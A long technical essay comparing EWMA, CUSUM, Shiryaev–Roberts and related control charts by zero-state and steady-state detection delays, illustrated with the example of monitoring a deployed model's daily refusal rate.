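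How much this matters depends on how often the average is so badly placed. In normal operation Z is at −0.5 or below on roughly 1.5% of days. It is just as likely to be at +0.5 or above, and from +0.5 the expected path needs only 2.6 days. The mean of 13 and 2.6 is 7.8, which is less than the 9.2 days from zero, so good luck saves more time than bad luck costs. This helps to explain why Lucas and Saccucci found a steady-state delay of 10.1 days for λ = 0.1, slightly shorter than the zero-state 10.3. (Their steady-state figures are of the cyclical kind.)

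The delay is longer than average if Z is at or near the opposite limit when the shift begins. For a chart with λ = 0.133 and a shift of one standard deviation, Lucas and Saccucci calculated a delay of 13.3 observations in this case, against a steady-state delay of 9.8. They called this situation "highly unlikely", but *The Monitoring of Linear Profiles and the Inertial Properties of Control Charts* (2004), a Virginia Tech dissertation, argues that under realistic assumptions worst-case performance is as informative as steady-state performance. The risk is small for an operator with one chart, at 1.5% of days, but a company that watches several hundred models or topics will have a few charts in this position on any given day.

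Woodall and Mahmoud proposed a measure of inertia in 2005, which they called signal resistance: the largest deviation from normal, in standard deviations, that a single observation can show without setting off an immediate alarm. For the upper limit of an EWMA chart it is

(limit − (1 − λ)Z)/λ.

In the example, the signal resistance is 6.2 when Z is zero and 10.7 when Z is −0.5. At −0.5, a day with 67 refusals, more than three times the normal number, could pass without a signal. The resistance reaches 11.8 when Z is at the lower limit. The resistance of a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 never exceeds 5.5, and that of the single-day rule is always 3. Smaller values of λ raise the EWMA chart's maximum resistance. Among Lucas and Saccucci's designs with an in-control ARL of 500, the maximum is 7.9 for λ = 0.25 and 16.3 for λ = 0.05. Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024) extended the idea to a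 signal resistance probability, which accounts for the distribution of the chart's statistic.

Woodall and Mahmoud concluded that an EWMA chart should also have a single-day limit, especially when λ is small. Lucas and Saccucci recommend the same combination and find that a single-day limit of 4 to 4.5 standard deviations works well for an in-control ARL of 500. In the example, a limit of 4 would raise an alarm at 38 refusals, whatever the EWMA's value. If a faulty filter pushed the refusal rate to 4%, the expected path would cross the EWMA limit on the second day if the EWMA started at zero, and on the third if it started at −0.5. The single-day limit would usually raise an alarm on the first day. It would do almost nothing to overcome the EWMA's inertia when the rate rises only to 2.44%, because a day at that rate has 38 or more refusals less than 1% of the time.

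### Choosing λ

A small λ averages over many days, which can reveal a small shift. A larger λ makes the chart respond faster but leaves more noise in the average, and at λ = 1 the chart becomes the single-day rule. The zero-state delays below, in days, are from Lucas and Saccucci, for charts with fixed limits on both sides and an in-control ARL of 500.

| λ | Limit (long-run standard deviations) | Rise to 2.22% | Rise to 2.44% | Rise to 2.89% |
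|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.615 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.814 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.998 | 48.2 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.054 | 71.2 | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.090 | 201 | 54.6 | 7.3 |

The delay in detecting the rise to 2.44% hardly changes between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.25, so the choice within that range matters mainly for other shifts. The best λ is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation and about 0.36 for a shift of two standard deviations. Lucas and Saccucci point out that values between 0.25 and 0.5, which were often recommended before their paper, suit shifts of two standard deviations. Zwetsloot and Woodall describe 0.1 as a common choice for a shift of one standard deviation. The best λ is slightly smaller if false alarms must be further apart, about 0.08 for a one-standard-deviation shift and an in-control ARL of 5,000.

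In 1986, J. Stuart Hunter had instead proposed picking the λ that best forecasts the next observation in past data. Lucas and Saccucci disagreed because the chart has to guard against future shifts that the past data may not contain. Their argument seems right for a deployed model. After a year of steady refusal rates, Hunter's method would favour a λ close to zero, regardless of how the next system update might change those rates.

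As with k in the CUSUM chart, the right λ depends on how many responses the operator checks each day. Lucas and Saccucci argue that someone who can take samples of any size has little need for an EWMA, because a large enough sample turns any shift that matters into a large one, and the single-day rule is best for large shifts. They make an exception for many chemical processes, where part of the variation is between batches and a larger sample does not reduce it. Live traffic is probably similar, since the mix of requests changes from day to day however many responses the operator reads.

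### Skewed counts

These run lengths assume that X is normally distributed, but real refusal counts are slightly skewed. With a mean of 20, a day with 34 or more refusals is about ten times as likely as a day with six or fewer, though both are at least 14 away from the mean.

Averaging removes much of this asymmetry. The daily count has a skewness of 0.22 (a symmetric distribution has zero), while Z with λ = 0.1 has a skewness of about 0.07. By a rough calculation, Z is then above its upper limit about a fifth more often than the normal distribution implies, and below its lower limit about a fifth less often. Under the single-day rule, the skewness of the daily count nearly doubles the number of false alarms. Montana State University's notes describe the EWMA as generally insensitive to non-normal data, which is a fair description for this example.

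Symmetric limits are less suitable for rarer events. If the normal refusal rate were 0.2%, or two refusals a day, Z would be about as skewed as a single day's count in the running example. *Two-Sided EWMA Charts for Monitoring Double Bounded Processes* (2022), which deals with rates between 0 and 1, warns that symmetric limits on a skewed statistic produce an "ARL-biased" chart. Such a chart can take longer to signal a small shift in one direction than to raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. For refusal counts, that direction is a fall. The paper also found that limits derived from the wrong distribution could change the in-control performance considerably. An operator who monitors rare events should therefore use the binomial distribution to calculate the upper and lower limits separately.

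### How analysts calculate run lengths

Roberts had to estimate run lengths by simulation. Lucas and Saccucci could calculate them because Z is a Markov chain, meaning that tomorrow's Z depends only on today's Z and tomorrow's X.

The method divides the interval between the two limits into many narrow cells and treats Z as always being at the middle of its cell. For each pair of cells, the analyst calculates the probability of moving from the first to the second in one day. These probabilities form a matrix Q. Each row sums to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of an alarm the next day from that row's cell. From Z = 0.5, for instance, an alarm the next day requires an X above 1.7, which has a probability of 4.5% in normal operation and 24% after the rise to 2.44%.

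Now let ℓ be the list of expected run lengths, with one entry for each starting cell. From any cell, the chart uses one more observation and then, if there was no alarm, continues from wherever it has landed. Hence

ℓ = **1** + Qℓ, and so ℓ = (I − Q)⁻¹**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones and I is the identity matrix. A chart without memory has just one cell. If its daily probability of an alarm is p, then Q = 1 − p and the formula gives 1/p, which is how the single-day rule comes to 741 days.

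The entry for the middle cell is the zero-state ARL. For a later shift, the analyst uses the in-control matrix to find the probability that Z is in each cell when the shift begins, given no alarm so far. The analyst then averages the entries of ℓ for the shifted process, weighted by those probabilities. *Another look at synthetic-type control charts* (Knoth, 2021) sets out this calculation for the steady-state delay, where the probabilities come from the leading eigenvector of the transposed matrix.

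More cells give a more accurate answer. Lucas and Saccucci used between 51 and 83 and extrapolated to infinitely many, and Zwetsloot and Woodall used 201. The alternative is to keep Z continuous and solve an integral equation. If ℓ(z) is the expected run length from Z = z, f is the density of X and the limits are ±H, then

ℓ(z) = 1 + (1/λ) ∫ ℓ(y) f((y − (1 − λ)z)/λ) dy, with y running from −H to H.

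The integral equation follows from the same reasoning as the matrix formula, with an integral in place of the sum. Stephen Crowder used this method in 1987, and Lucas and Saccucci's zero-state results agree with his to about three significant digits. Widening limits complicate both methods, because the probabilities of crossing a limit then change from day to day. Steiner handled this with a Markov chain whose probabilities change over time, and Knoth's free R package spc handles it with integral equations.

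Without the Markov property, analysts have to return to simulation. To study the more elaborate chart mentioned above, Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez stored up to 10,000 past observations per run and simulated 100 million runs for each setting.

### Compared with the CUSUM chart

Lucas and Saccucci used their method to compare an EWMA with λ = 0.133 and fixed limits at 2.856 standard deviations with a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both have an in-control ARL of 465. In terms of the running example, the delays in days are:

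| Rise to | EWMA, zero-state | CUSUM, zero-state | EWMA, steady-state | CUSUM, steady-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.22% | 33.3 | 38.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| 2.44% | 10.1 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 2.89% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The EWMA is clearly faster at detecting the smallest rise. For the rise to 2.44%, the shift both charts target, the EWMA signals 0.3 days sooner if the rise is there from the first day, and the CUSUM signals 0.2 days sooner if it comes late. Lucas and Saccucci attribute the CUSUM's better steady-state performance to the EWMA's inertia, because chance observations on one side of normal can delay its response to a shift towards the other side. They saw little practical difference between the two charts and advised organisations already using one to stay with it.

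## The case for testing charts with a shift at the start

The zero-state test is as old as the CUSUM chart. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky's *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Page judged the chart in 1954 by its mean time to a false alarm and its mean time to detect a change present from the start. Researchers still use the test partly because it is convenient. It also has a mathematical justification, which is strong for the CUSUM chart but fails for many charts researchers compare with it.

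### Convenience, and faults that are there on day 1

In the matrix method for calculating run lengths, the zero-state delay is a single entry in the list of results. To report the delay for a late shift, an analyst has to choose when the shift occurs and how to treat runs that have already ended in a false alarm. For the upward CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, about 35% of simulated runs would end in a false alarm before day 400 and be left out of the average. If the chart restarts after a false alarm, the analyst also has to choose the restarting value.

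These extra steps leave room for mistakes. Knoth found that Crosier's 1986 method for calculating the conditional steady-state delay is wrong, and that papers from 2014 and 2019 reached the same wrong result, though the effect on the numbers was small. Zero-state figures can also be wrong, but outsiders need little information to check them. Knoth and colleagues repeated a published simulation of CUSUM charts with extra alarm rules, using 100 million runs instead of the original 5,000. For a shift of half a standard deviation, they got 26.7 observations, compared with 25.6 in the original. The results agreed closely for larger shifts.

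The zero-state test also fixes the shift at day 1, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate when shifts tend to happen. An average over many change times depends on how likely each one is, and an operator who has just launched a model has little basis for guessing.

For some faults, day 1 is the right time to start the shift in a test. Suppose an operator starts a new chart with each release of a model. If a release makes the model refuse too often, the first batch is already affected. The chart can detect this only if the normal refusal rate was estimated from other data, such as the previous release or tests before launch, because a baseline estimated from the first weeks would include the fault.

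The same thing can happen after an alarm. An operator who sees the refusal rate rise might blame a recent revision of the system prompt, undo it and restart the chart at zero. If the cause was a new filter, the shift is present from the restarted chart's first observation. With a delay of about 10 days each time, the second alarm would come about 20 days after the filter changed.

### Lorden's worst case

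Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out that, among charts that meet a given in-control ARL, none has the shortest delay at every change time. For instance, narrower limits in the first week speed up detection in that week, but the operator then has to widen the later limits slightly to keep the same in-control ARL.

Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proposed comparing charts by their worst case instead. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, had quality control in mind, and much of Lorden's early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. Lorden's criterion is the worst-case delay, which in full notation is

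J(L) = sup over τ ≥ 1 of ess sup E_τ[(L − τ + 1)⁺ | X₁, …, X_{τ−1}].

E_τ is the expected value when the shift begins at observation τ. The superscript plus replaces negative values with zero, so a run that ends in a false alarm before the shift adds no delay. "Sup" takes the largest value over all change times, and "ess sup" takes the largest over all earlier data, ignoring histories with probability zero.

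Lorden's problem is to make J(L) as small as possible among all charts with

E_∞(L) ≥ γ,

where E_∞ is the expected value when no shift ever occurs and γ is the shortest mean time to a false alarm that the operator will accept.

For a CUSUM chart, J(L) equals the zero-state delay, so calculating it doesn't require checking every change time and every possible history.

### Why zero is the worst place for a CUSUM to be

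Suppose two CUSUM charts receive the same data from day 400 onwards, but one ends day 399 with a sum of 2 and the other with a sum of 0. Each day both charts add the same score, and each resets to zero if its own sum would be negative. The sum that started higher can therefore never fall below the other, though the two may meet at zero and be identical from then on. The chart that started at 2 must raise its alarm on the same day as the other or earlier.

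The 13-day example shows this on a small scale. The sum was already at 0.40 by chance when the rise came on day 6. A chart started from zero that morning would have been 0.40 lower on each later day and still passed the threshold on day 13, at 5.26.

Wang and Xie turn this comparison into a short proof. The past affects a CUSUM chart's future only through the current sum. If the sum is s just before the shift, then

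E_τ[L − τ + 1 | L ≥ τ, C_{τ−1} = s] ≤ E_τ[L − τ + 1 | L ≥ τ, C_{τ−1} = 0] = E₁(L).

The inequality follows from the two-chart comparison. The equality holds because a chart at zero just before the shift is equivalent to a new chart with a shift on day 1, provided that observations after the shift are independent of those before it. Averaging over s gives D(τ) ≤ D(1) for every change time. Wang and Xie state the result for this average, but the inequality holds for each possible s, so it also holds for the worst history, and J(L) = E₁(L).

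If a CUSUM chart takes 10.3 days on average to detect a rise to 2.44% that begins on day 1, its expected delay is therefore at most 10.3 days when the same rise begins on day 40 or day 400. The same holds for a pair of sums that track rises and falls, because both start at zero.

The bound is also fairly tight. In normal operation, the daily sum with k = 0.5 is exactly zero, its worst position, on about 53% of days, so the chart's steady-state delay is only slightly shorter than its zero-state delay.

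### Moustakides's theorem

The bound doesn't show whether another chart could do better. Lorden answered this for the limit in which false alarms become very rare. The argument starts with a one-sided test for a rise beginning on a given day, which has a probability of at most α of ever signalling if nothing has changed. The operator starts a fresh copy of the test each day and raises an alarm when any copy signals. Lorden proved that the mean time to a false alarm is then at least 1/α, and that a shift on day 1 takes no longer to detect than it would with the first copy alone.

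If each copy is a running total of log-likelihood scores with threshold ln(1/α), the copies together form a CUSUM chart with the same threshold. For a threshold of h = 5, the argument shows that the mean time between false alarms is at least e⁵ ≈ 148 days. The true mean is about 938 days, so this bound is very conservative.

Lorden also showed that, for large γ, no chart can have a worst-case delay much below

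ln(γ)/I,

where I is the expected score of one observation after the shift, and that the CUSUM chart reaches this limit. In the running example I = 0.5 and ln(938)/0.5 is 13.7 days, well above the real 10.3, because the formula leaves out terms that still matter at realistic false-alarm rates.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the need for a limit. The theorem assumes that:

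- all observations are independent;
- every observation before the shift has the same known distribution;
- every observation after the shift has the same known distribution, different from the first.

If a CUSUM chart sums the exact log-likelihood ratios and its threshold gives E_∞(L) = γ, then no other rule with an in-control ARL of at least γ has a smaller J(L). This holds for any γ.

The proof is easiest to picture as a game between the chart's operator and an opponent who introduces the shift. *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) shows that J(L) is the largest average delay the opponent could cause by watching the data and deciding each day whether to introduce the shift. Against a CUSUM chart, the opponent can do no better than to act when the sum is at zero. Every zero is equally good, so the opponent can choose among them at random. If the opponent does so with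 the right probabilities, the operator needs to know only the current sum, and the operator's best reply is to stop when it passes a fixed threshold, as the CUSUM chart does. Any other chart with the same in-control ARL does no better against this opponent, so its worst-case delay cannot be smaller. Ya'acov Ritov used a similar idea in 1990 to give a second proof of the theorem.

The theorem applies only to the size of shift that the chart targets, and only if the chart's scores are exact log-likelihood ratios. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) replaces these scores with an approximation. It notes that the classical results apply to the true log-likelihood ratio and claims no optimality for its own charts.

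The bound on the delay needs much weaker assumptions. The two-chart comparison works with any scores, including scores for the wrong shift, because it relies only on both charts adding the same numbers. If the rate rises to 2.22% and the chart targets 2.44%, the zero-state delay is long, at about 39 days, but no other change time gives a longer expected delay. The bound does require the data before the shift to be independent of the data after it. If quiet days tend to follow quiet days, a shift that comes after a quiet week could take longer to detect than one on day 1.

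### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Lorden's criterion uses the worst case for both the change time and the history before it. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, call this "overly pessimistic" and prefer a criterion that averages over histories.

Moustakides disagrees in the 2008 paper. Averaging over histories makes sense if the time of the shift is unrelated to the earlier data, but in some applications the data contain information about the events that trigger a shift. Monitoring a deployed model could be one of them. Suppose a provider sees unusually few refusals for two weeks, worries that a safeguard has failed, and tightens a filter. The refusal rate then rises just after a run of low days, when a CUSUM chart for rises is probably at zero and an EWMA is probably below the baseline. A simulation that sets the change time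 independently of the data would miss this connection. Moustakides warns that such simulations are likely to favour charts designed for independent change times.

The dispute makes no practical difference for a CUSUM chart, because its worst-case delay equals the zero-state delay whether the analyst averages over histories or takes the worst one. No matter when the provider in the example tightened the filter, the expected delay would be at most 10.3 days, as long as the daily counts are independent.

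### Charts that can be worse off than when they started

An EWMA starts in the middle of its range, so on about half of normal days it is worse placed to detect a rise than at launch. Later delays can therefore be longer than its zero-state delay.

A zero-state comparison therefore favors the EWMA chart. Lucas and Saccucci's EWMA chart is slightly faster than their CUSUM chart if the rise to 2.44% is present on day 1, but that is the worst case only for the CUSUM chart. When each chart faces its own worst case, the CUSUM chart detects the rise almost three days sooner (10.4 days against 13.3).

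Compound charts have the same problem, but it is harder to see. One design, which Abbas and colleagues proposed in 2013, smooths the data with an EWMA, Q, and then feeds Q into a CUSUM. The chart's memory includes Q as well as the sum, so the chart lacks the CUSUM's guarantee even though the sum starts at zero and cannot go lower. Knoth and colleagues point out that the chart's worst state is a sum of zero with Q far below the baseline.

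With a smoothing constant of 0.1, the chart's reference value settles at about 0.115. By a rough calculation, if Q is at the baseline when the mean of X rises to 1, its expected path passes 0.115 on the second day and the sum starts to grow. If Q is at −0.5, this happens on the sixth day. The sum is zero at the time of the shift in both cases, so the sum alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Knoth and colleagues tested this by setting the first observation to a chosen value between −4 and 4 standard deviations, starting the shift at the second observation, and simulating the delay. A low first observation left the CUSUM chart's delay at its zero-state level but raised the compound chart's delay clearly above the zero-state figure.

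The two-chart comparison suggests a simple check for other designs. The zero-state delay is an upper bound on all later delays if a higher starting value can never postpone the alarm, the chart's whole memory starts at its lowest possible value, and the alarm limits don't change over time. An EWMA for detecting rises passes this check if it resets to the baseline whenever it would fall below it, but an ordinary EWMA doesn't.

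### Head starts

Even a CUSUM chart loses the guarantee if it starts above zero. In 1982, James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed starting it above zero deliberately, to deal with faults that are present at launch or survive an attempted repair. They called the higher starting value a head start and recommended setting it to half the threshold h, which is 2.5 when h = 5.

After a rise to 2.44%, a chart at 2.5 has only half the usual distance to climb, which takes about five days instead of ten. Siegmund's approximation gives a better estimate if we adapt it to a chart that starts at s, well above zero:

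ARL(s) ≈ [exp(−2Δb) − exp(−2Δx) + 2Δ(b − x)] / (2Δ²), with x = s + 0.583.

Here b = h + 1.166 and Δ = 0.5, as before. The result for s = 2.5 is 6.1 days, compared with 10.3 without the head start.

Starting the sum above zero only slightly increases false alarms. If the refusal rate is normal at launch, the sum usually drifts back to zero within a week or so, and the chart then behaves like a CUSUM that started at zero. The sum has roughly a 4% chance of reaching the threshold before it first returns to zero. The mean time to a false alarm falls from 938 days to about 903, and raising the threshold by 0.04 restores it.

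The head start has almost no effect on how quickly the chart detects a shift on day 400, because by then the sum no longer depends on its starting value. The table compares detection delays, in days, for a rise to 2.44%. The charts are two-sided, and the figures for the plain CUSUM and the EWMA come from Lucas and Saccucci.

| Chart | Rise on day 1 | Rise after a long quiet period | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
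| CUSUM | 10.4 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| CUSUM with head start of 2.5 | about 6 | about 9.6 | 10.4 |
| EWMA (λ = 0.133, fixed limits) | 10.1 | 9.8 | 13.3 |

An operator who worries about faulty releases should probably use a head start, but someone could also misuse it to make a chart look good in a zero-state test. With a threshold of 5.4 and a starting sum of 4.9, the same approximation again gives an in-control ARL of about 938 days, and the zero-state delay is only about two days. But the delay is about 11 days for a shift that occurs when the sum is at zero, which is longer than for the plain chart. About one new chart in three also gives a false alarm before its sum first returns to zero, and neither problem shows up in the in-control ARL or the zero-state delay.

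The widening limits of an EWMA give it a milder head start. Synthetic charts also had a head start, which their inventors did not mention. A zero-state run length is therefore informative only if the reader also knows where the chart starts.

### Pollak's criterion and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

The main alternative to Lorden's criterion comes from Moshe Pollak. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985), also looks for the worst change time but averages over the earlier data, so the quantity to minimise is the largest value of D(τ). The chart most closely linked to it is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed independently in the 1960s. Its statistic is

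R = (1 + R) × Λ, starting at R = 0,

where the R on the right is yesterday's value and Λ is the likelihood ratio for today's data (exp(X − 0.5) in the daily example). The chart raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold A, and its in-control ARL is at least A. A CUSUM chart keeps only the most favourable starting day for the shift, whereas R adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days.

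The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R starts at its lowest possible value, and a higher R never delays an alarm, so the zero-state delay is the worst case for this chart too. By Moustakides's theorem, that delay cannot be shorter than the CUSUM chart's when the two charts have equal in-control ARLs. A zero-state test on those terms will therefore never show Shiryaev–Roberts to be faster, even though Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that it is faster when the shift comes late. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that the procedure minimises the sum of expected delays over all change times for a given in-control ARL. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky explain that this is equivalent to minimising the delay for a distant shift when the operator restarts the chart after every false alarm.

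Pollak proposed starting R at a random value, drawn from the distribution that R settles into during a long period without a shift or an alarm. R then has the same distribution on day 1 as on day 400, provided no shift or alarm has occurred, so D(τ) is the same for every change time. Pollak proved that this chart comes extremely close to the smallest possible maximum of D(τ) when false alarms are rare. More than two decades later, *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009) showed that the chart is not always exactly optimal, using a counterexample in which the best chart is a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a carefully chosen fixed starting value.

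## The case for testing charts with a shift after a long quiet period

If the refusal rate is already raised on the first day of monitoring, every observation comes from after the shift, so a chart can give old observations as much weight as new ones without losing anything. If the rate rises on day 400, observations from the first 399 days contain no information about the new level, and a chart that still gives them much weight will react slowly. A zero-state test cannot reveal this weakness because it contains no data from before the shift.

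Sven Knoth, William Woodall and several co-authors have based a critique of recent control charts on this point. In *Dubious new control chart designs*, Knoth, Tercero-Gomez and colleagues (2021) list the faults they see in two decades of new "memory-type" charts: good zero-state results that hide poor steady-state ones, needless complexity, comparisons with weak alternatives, and too much weight on the distant past. Some of the charts' inventors have replied, and they are right on a few points.

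### An average of everything since launch

The clearest example is a chart that plots the average of all daily values of X since launch, where X is again the number of standard deviations by which a day's refusal rate is above the normal 2%. Until the model drifts, the average of n days has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, so limits of ±3/√n seem natural. These limits narrow from ±3 on day 1 to ±0.3 on day 100.

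If the rate is already 2.44% at launch, X has a mean of 1 every day, so the expected average is 1 from the start. The upper limit falls to 1 on day 9.

Now suppose the rise comes after q quiet days. After m days at the new rate, the expected average is only m/(q + m), because the quiet days dilute it. It reaches the limit when

m/(q + m) = 3/√(q + m), which gives m = (9 + √(81 + 36q))/2.

| Quiet days before the rise | Days until the expected average crosses the limit |
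|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 30 | 22 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 365 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

These times follow the expected path and are not average run lengths. For long quiet periods they grow roughly as 3√q, so there is no upper bound. The expected delay of the CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, by contrast, never exceeds its zero-state value of 10.3 days. In a zero-state test the two charts would look about equally good. (A betting test that runs from launch and loses a little on every quiet day can have the same weakness as the running average.)

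The example simplifies the progressive mean chart, which Abbas and colleagues proposed in 2012. The example's limits of 3/√n would not work in a published comparison, because the mean time to a false alarm, E(L), would be infinite. If E(L) were finite, then by a result of Wald's, the expected square of the sum of all X up to the alarm would equal E(L). But an alarm requires that square to exceed 9L, so its expected value would also have to exceed 9E(L), which is a contradiction. Nobody could therefore match this chart's in-control ARL to another chart's.

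The progressive mean chart has limits that narrow faster, at ±c/n^(0.5 + p). The original version used p = 0.2, and a later one used values from 0.35 to 0.5. With p = 0.35, c = 6.415 gives an in-control ARL of about 200. After a one-standard-deviation rise, the expected path then crosses the limit in about 9 days if the rise is present at launch, 16 days if it follows 365 quiet days, and 18 days if it follows 1,000. This delay grows much less than in the simplified chart, but for any p below 0.5 it still has no upper bound as the quiet period lengthens. Knoth and colleagues found that lowering p makes the chart faster at launch and slower later, so tuning p on zero-state results would make the chart slower to detect late shifts.

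### Two kinds of long quiet period

"After a long quiet period" can mean that the chart has raised no alarm since launch (the conditional version) or that it has restarted after each false alarm (the cyclical version).

The conditional steady-state delay is the limit of D(τ), as defined earlier. For the cyclical one, let L₁, L₂ and so on be the run lengths between successive restarts, and let I be the number of the first alarm that comes at or after the shift, so that L₁ + … + L_I ≥ τ. With L⋆ = L₁ + … + L_I, the cyclical steady-state delay is

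lim E(L⋆ − τ + 1) as τ → ∞.

No run drops out of this average. A false alarm before the shift simply begins a new run.

*The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* distinguishes the conditional and cyclical cases by what someone looking at a chart on an arbitrary day knows. In the conditional case they know only that there has been no alarm so far, and in the cyclical case only that every alarm so far was false. The cyclical case fits a long deployment better, because an upward CUSUM that averages 938 days between false alarms has roughly a 69% chance of at least one within three years.

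The conditional and cyclical versions nearly agree for ordinary charts. The same paper gives figures for EWMA charts that track several quantities at once, with an in-control ARL of 200. For two quantities and λ = 0.1, the mean time from an arbitrary late day to the next false alarm is 192.6 observations in the conditional version and 192.7 in the cyclical one. For 50 quantities and λ = 0.05, the figures are 174.1 and 176.0. Researchers have sometimes confused the two versions, which matters less when the values are this close. Prabhu and Runger announced conditional results in 1997 but calculated cyclical ones. Knoth (2021), in *Steady-state average run length(s)*, calls the general use of steady-state measures "often-careless".

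The distinction between conditional and cyclical delay matters for a running average. Restarting the chart after a false alarm discards the earlier quiet days, so when a rise comes on day 1,000, the chart averages only the days since the last false alarm. The conditional delay can grow without limit as the quiet period lengthens, while the cyclical delay levels off. Widening the limits to make false alarms rarer therefore slows detection in two ways, because the chart needs stronger evidence to signal and is also likely to include a longer history when the rise comes.

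### Progressive mean and homogeneously weighted charts

In *The impracticality of homogeneously weighted moving average and progressive mean control chart approaches*, Knoth, Tercero-Gómez and colleagues (2021) calculated the conditional expected delay for the progressive mean chart and a related chart. They found that both perform well only if the change comes at the start of monitoring. EWMA and CUSUM charts performed more consistently across change times, and well-designed ones could outperform both even in the zero-state comparison.

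The relative is the homogeneously weighted moving average (HWMA) chart, which Nasir Abbas introduced in 2018. It plots

H = λX + (1 − λ) × (the average of all earlier X).

On day 400, an HWMA with λ = 0.1 gives that day's value a weight of 10% and each of the 399 earlier values a weight of 0.23%. An EWMA with the same λ gives the day 399 value a weight of 9%, 40 times as much. If a rise begins on day 399, the EWMA on day 400 gives substantial weight to both high days, while the HWMA gives very little to the first.

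Malela-Majika, Human and Chatterjee (2024) review 55 publications on HWMA-type charts in *Homogeneously Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* and reprint the main results from both sides. With λ = 0.1, the HWMA takes 81.5 observations on average to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation at the start, and the EWMA takes 103.3. For a shift of one standard deviation, the EWMA is faster even at the start, at 8.2 observations against 9.4. The HWMA detects the smaller shift faster only for change times below 53. Its delay for small shifts keeps growing with the change time, whereas the EWMA's levels off.

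The inventors of the progressive mean chart have largely accepted the criticism. *Progressive mean as a special case of exponentially weighted moving average* (Abbas and Riaz, 2022) discusses how the chart's performance declines in steady state and proposes running a Shewhart chart, such as the single-day rule, alongside it. This limits the delay, but for a rise to 2.44% the limit is the single-day rule's 44 days, so the remedy mainly helps with large shifts.

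The defence of the HWMA chart is more combative. In *On Reassessment of the HWMA Chart for Process Monitoring*, Riaz, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) accuse the critics of a "biased comparison" and answer several of their objections.

One objection was that the chart weights all past observations equally. Riaz and colleagues point out that each observation's weight still falls over time. With λ = 0.1, the first observation has a weight of 4.5% on day 21 and 3% on day 31. This does not help with a late shift, because the weights of all past observations fall together, so old data never lose weight relative to more recent past data.

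Riaz and colleagues also object that the critics examined change times only up to 500. They ran 100,000 simulations per setting with an in-control ARL of 500 and compared HWMA and EWMA charts with the same λ. With λ = 0.03, the HWMA eventually outperformed the EWMA for every shift size they tried, from an eighth of a standard deviation to six, and in most cases reached its steady state only after day 500. With λ = 0.1 or 0.25, it was better for shifts above two standard deviations and worse for smaller ones. With λ = 0.5, the threshold was three standard deviations.

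The formula for H suggests why. As the quiet period lengthens, the average of all earlier days settles at zero and stops varying, so H reduces to λX. The limits shrink to ±cλ, where c is the designer's chosen multiple of the standard deviation, and the chart signals whenever X is beyond ±c. After a very long quiet period, an HWMA chart is therefore a single-day rule. Such rules detect large shifts well and small ones poorly, which is the pattern that Riaz and colleagues report for λ = 0.1 and above.

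At λ = 0.03, the chart probably detects late shifts quickly partly because it also raises more false alarms by then. A single-day rule with limits on both sides needs c = 3.09 for an in-control ARL of 500. A young HWMA chart with a small λ moves slowly and seldom crosses its limits, so the designer has to set c lower to bring the average down to 500. Once the chart is old, those limits are too narrow. If c were 2.5, for instance, the old chart would raise a false alarm about every 80 days and detect a one-standard-deviation shift in about 15. An in-control ARL measured from launch would not reveal this increase in false alarms.

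So the critics' claim that EWMA is better in steady state is too broad if it covers every shift size and change time. The defence still gives an operator little reason to choose the chart, because its sensitivity and false-alarm rate both depend on how long it has been running. Malela-Majika and colleagues give no verdict, but they conclude that the best weighting will probably give small weights to earlier observations.

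### The synthetic chart and its hidden head start

A chart can also do well in a zero-state test because of where it starts. In 2000, Wu and Spedding proposed the synthetic chart and reported that it had better zero-state run lengths than older charts. It raises an alarm when two observations fall outside a limit and the second comes within H observations of the first. Davis and Woodall showed in 2002 that the calculation treated the last observation before monitoring as outside the limit, so one more was enough for an alarm. They recommended judging the chart by its steady-state run length and giving an older rule of the same type the same advantage.

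The size of the advantage follows from formulas that Knoth gives. Let p be the probability that an observation is outside the limit. With the head start, the average run length is

1/(p × [1 − (1 − p)^H]).

A chart without the head start must first wait for one observation outside the limit. This takes 1/p observations on average, where p is the probability that an observation falls outside the limit. The chart is then in the same state as the other chart was at the start, so its average run length is longer by exactly 1/p.

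For a shift of one standard deviation and an in-control ARL of 500, Knoth found that H = 21 gives the shortest zero-state delay. The limits are then about 2.57 standard deviations from normal, and p is 5.9% after the shift. In the running example, a rise to 2.44% would take about 24 days to detect if it came at launch, but about 41 days if it came on day 22. During the first 21 days, a single day outside the limits is enough to raise an alarm. If there has been no alarm by day 22, there has been no such day, and the head start is gone. For much later rises, the delay is about 39 days. An EWMA with λ = 0.1 takes about 10 days whether the rise comes at launch or later.

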